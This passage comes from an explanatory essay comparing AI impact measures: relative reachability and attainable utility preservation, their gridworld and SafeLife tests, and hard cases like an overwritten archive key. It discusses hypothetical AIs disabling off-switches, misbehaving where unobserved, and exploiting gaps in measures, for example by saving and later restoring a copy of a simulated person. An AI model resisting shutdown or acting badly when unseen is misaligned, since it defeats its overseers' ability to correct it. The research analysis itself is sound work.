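Even so, Krakovna found that running the experiments made her ideas clearer. Filan, the host, had predicted by reasoning alone what relative reachability would do in one case, and later realised he was completely wrong because he had missed something in the definition. None of these experiments included a computation footprint, so predictions about how an AI would respond to one come from the same sort of informal reasoning.

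Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, which has odd results. Suppose a designer describes the site with forty yes-or-no features, such as whether the archive is readable and whether a certain vase is intact, and the AI could have brought about any combination of them. In the simplest version, permanently losing one feature makes half the combinations unreachable, so d is 0.5 whether the AI breaks the vase or makes the archive unreadable. A second permanent loss adds 0.25, and the eleventh adds only about 0.0005.

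The designer could correct this by giving more weight to states in which the archive survives, but that would build human values into the measure. Choosing the forty features would already have done so to some extent.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's measure, attainable utility preservation, replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't trying to achieve. For each one, Q is how well the agent could achieve that goal if it started now. If there are m auxiliary goals, the penalty for an action is the average change in Q compared with doing nothing:

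penalty(action) = (1/m) Σ |Q(nothing) − Q(action)|

Lindner and colleagues show that both measures belong to one family. In the notation used for relative reachability, its general form is

d = Σ wₓ f[Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(a)]

where each x is a source of value, wₓ is its weight, and f says how to treat a gain or a loss. Turner's version gives every goal the same weight and uses the absolute difference, so it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Relative reachability penalises only losses.

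*Towards a New Impact Measure* gives a small example in which an agent can either knock over a bucket of paint, which paints the next square, or enter a closet through a one-way door. The table shows how well the agent could achieve each of four auxiliary goals after each action.

| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After spilling the paint | After entering the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
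| Square not painted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average change | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Turner divides the penalty by the effect of a small reference action, here 0.5, which gives penalties of 0.5 for spilling the paint and 1 for entering the closet. The agent's actual task is to paint the square, which is worth 1. Spilling the paint scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and entering the closet scores 0 − 1 = −1, so the agent spills the paint and then does nothing.

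The penalty on gains can deter an agent from disabling its off-switch. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that a person will switch it off. If it does nothing, it has a 5% chance of being able to pursue any of its auxiliary goals. Disabling the switch raises that chance to 100%, a change of 0.95 for every goal, and dividing by 0.5 gives a penalty of 1.9. No task is worth more than 1, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

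Turner expected this to bring in some human values indirectly. If operators switch off an AI only when they see it misbehave, then misbehaving changes its chance of staying on, and therefore all its abilities at once. This gives the AI a reason to avoid whatever its operators would disapprove of. Shah thought that if the measure depended mainly on this effect, it would no longer be value-agnostic. Turner pointed out that the effect doesn't require anyone to teach the AI any values.

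Shah's objection matters for the impossibility claim because a measure that relies on people's reactions isn't a counterexample to that claim in spirit. Such a measure also protects only what the operators notice. Turner accepted that the AI might still do small bad things if it were practically sure nobody would find out.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Turner tested his measure in seven gridworlds, using the possible states of the board as auxiliary goals. The tests covered the box and the corner, a vase, a moving dog, a burning building, the sushi, a vase on a conveyor belt, and an off-switch. He thought relative reachability would pass the first six and fail the off-switch test.

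His agent waited until its plan was nearly finished before crossing the dog's path. The penalty for each action is calculated as if the agent would then stop, and stopping in the dog's path would have had consequences. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent that jumps. The penalty for jumping is calculated as if the agent would do nothing afterwards, so its plan to land safely doesn't reduce the penalty.

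A critic told Turner that claiming success from such simple tests was like using noughts and crosses to prove that a program is intelligent. Turner accepted part of the criticism but thought the results supported the basic idea.

In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli applied the method to SafeLife, a set of much larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Their agent had to complete a task, such as building patterns, without disrupting other patterns on the board. They found that preserving the agent's ability to achieve a single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects.

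The SafeLife result is the best evidence for Turner's position, because a random goal contains no information about what people want. It fits his conjecture that most goals depend on power, so that an agent which preserves its ability to do one thing tends to preserve its ability to do others. But SafeLife is a game in which everything of value is a pattern on the board, so a random goal has a fair chance of involving the patterns that the designers wanted to protect. A random goal about the physical world is far less likely to involve one particular archive.

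### The archive and the replaced mind

In its simplest version, relative reachability gives no penalty for overwriting the archive's key. It counts the old state as reachable if some sequence of actions leads back to it, and the processor can write the old key in four operations, even though nobody knows which key to write. A designer could fix the measure by counting a state as reachable only if the agent knows enough to bring it about.

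Turner's measure does better because it uses the agent's own expectations. Suppose one auxiliary goal out of a hundred is to display a document from the archive. Once the key is gone, the AI's expected success at that goal falls from 1 to almost 0, so the penalty is 0.01. If freeing the disk space is worth 0.01 to the task, any μ above 1 deters the AI, whereas with a computation count μ had to exceed 2 × 10¹⁷.

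This assumes that the designer has included a goal that needs the archive and that the AI can display the archive's documents. If only the archivist can open the files, and the AI couldn't get her to help, overwriting the key takes nothing away from the AI, so the penalty would be zero even though the archivist had lost access to all of them.

The case of the simulated person whom the AI replaces with a search for primes is harder still. If the AI deletes her, the loss could show up in both measures, with the same qualifications. If it first saves a copy, it can restart her at any time, so it loses almost no options. She might stay switched off for a century with very little measured impact. The AI could also run her in pain for a day and then restore the earlier copy, which would leave every option as it was.

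The clinic's server is an easier case for a measure of lost options. Untreated patients may die, and a dead patient can't later recover, so the measure would penalise the AI if it covered the patients at all. Many of the computation count's failures therefore come from counting computation, but measures of options share the failure shown by the saved copy and the day of pain.

### Impact as something that happens to people

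Turner later decided that he and others should have started by asking why some events seem like a big deal to someone, instead of how different two states of the world are. His answer was that an event has an impact on a person if it changes how well she can get what she wants.

Turner offered several thought experiments. A $20,000 bonus feels equally important to its recipient whether or not they know what anything is made of. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the universe enormously but make no difference to anyone. Creatures who cared only about pebbles would disagree with us about which events matter, even if they agreed with us on every physical fact. Turner concluded that the state of the world is the wrong thing to measure, because objects matter only through what they allow someone to do. By that standard, counting the operations performed in a region also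 measures the wrong thing.

This account explains impact on people in terms of their values, so it seems to support Krakovna and Shah. But Turner didn't think an impact penalty had to contain those values. In a comment under Armstrong's post about the bucket, he called the example "the wrong framing". In his view, the AI doesn't need to know whether the water is precious, as long as it avoids taking power away from people, so that they can still correct it.

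His later version of the penalty follows from this. It applies only when the AI becomes better able to achieve its own goal, not when it becomes less able. This version is aimed at an AI that gathers power, but it protects the archive much less, since an AI that erases the key gains only a little disk space. It would not protect the bucket or the vase at all. Armstrong's *Low impact versus low side effects* (2017) had already distinguished these two aims, although the penalties for both are based on distance from a baseline.

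Measuring people's power directly would protect the archivist. The designer would have to specify who counts as a person and what range of goals to consider, but not which of those goals people actually have. This would require more information about values than counting operations does, but less than describing those values in full. The measure would also register the gradual loss of control that Christiano feared, unless the baseline already included it.

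### Putting some values back

Other researchers have tried to supply the missing information without writing it all down. Lindner and colleagues describe a method in which an agent asks a human overseer which features of its surroundings it may change. In another, the agent infers what people care about from the current state of the world, assuming that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. In 2020, Krakovna and others proposed rewarding an agent for remaining able to carry out future tasks, which requires the designer to say what those tasks might be.

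The two 2026 tests of language-model agents described earlier, one on office tasks and one on favours, also relied on human values. Neither included a value-agnostic measure or a count of computation, so they don't show which side of the older dispute is right. They do show that designers can get useful results for a narrow job by stating what people want.

A value-agnostic measure might still be useful as evidence that a change is important. An argument on Arbital concerns an AI that can learn which changes are big but not which are important. If 1% of big changes are important, the AI can at least treat every big change as having a 1% chance of being important. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggest that a high impact score could prompt the AI to ask its designer for feedback.

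A computation footprint could serve as such a prompt. If 1% of plans that need more than a thousand server-days are harmful, people would review about a hundred plans for each harmful one they find, which may be worthwhile when the harm is large. But the footprint would never prompt a question about overwriting the archive's key, because that takes very little computation.
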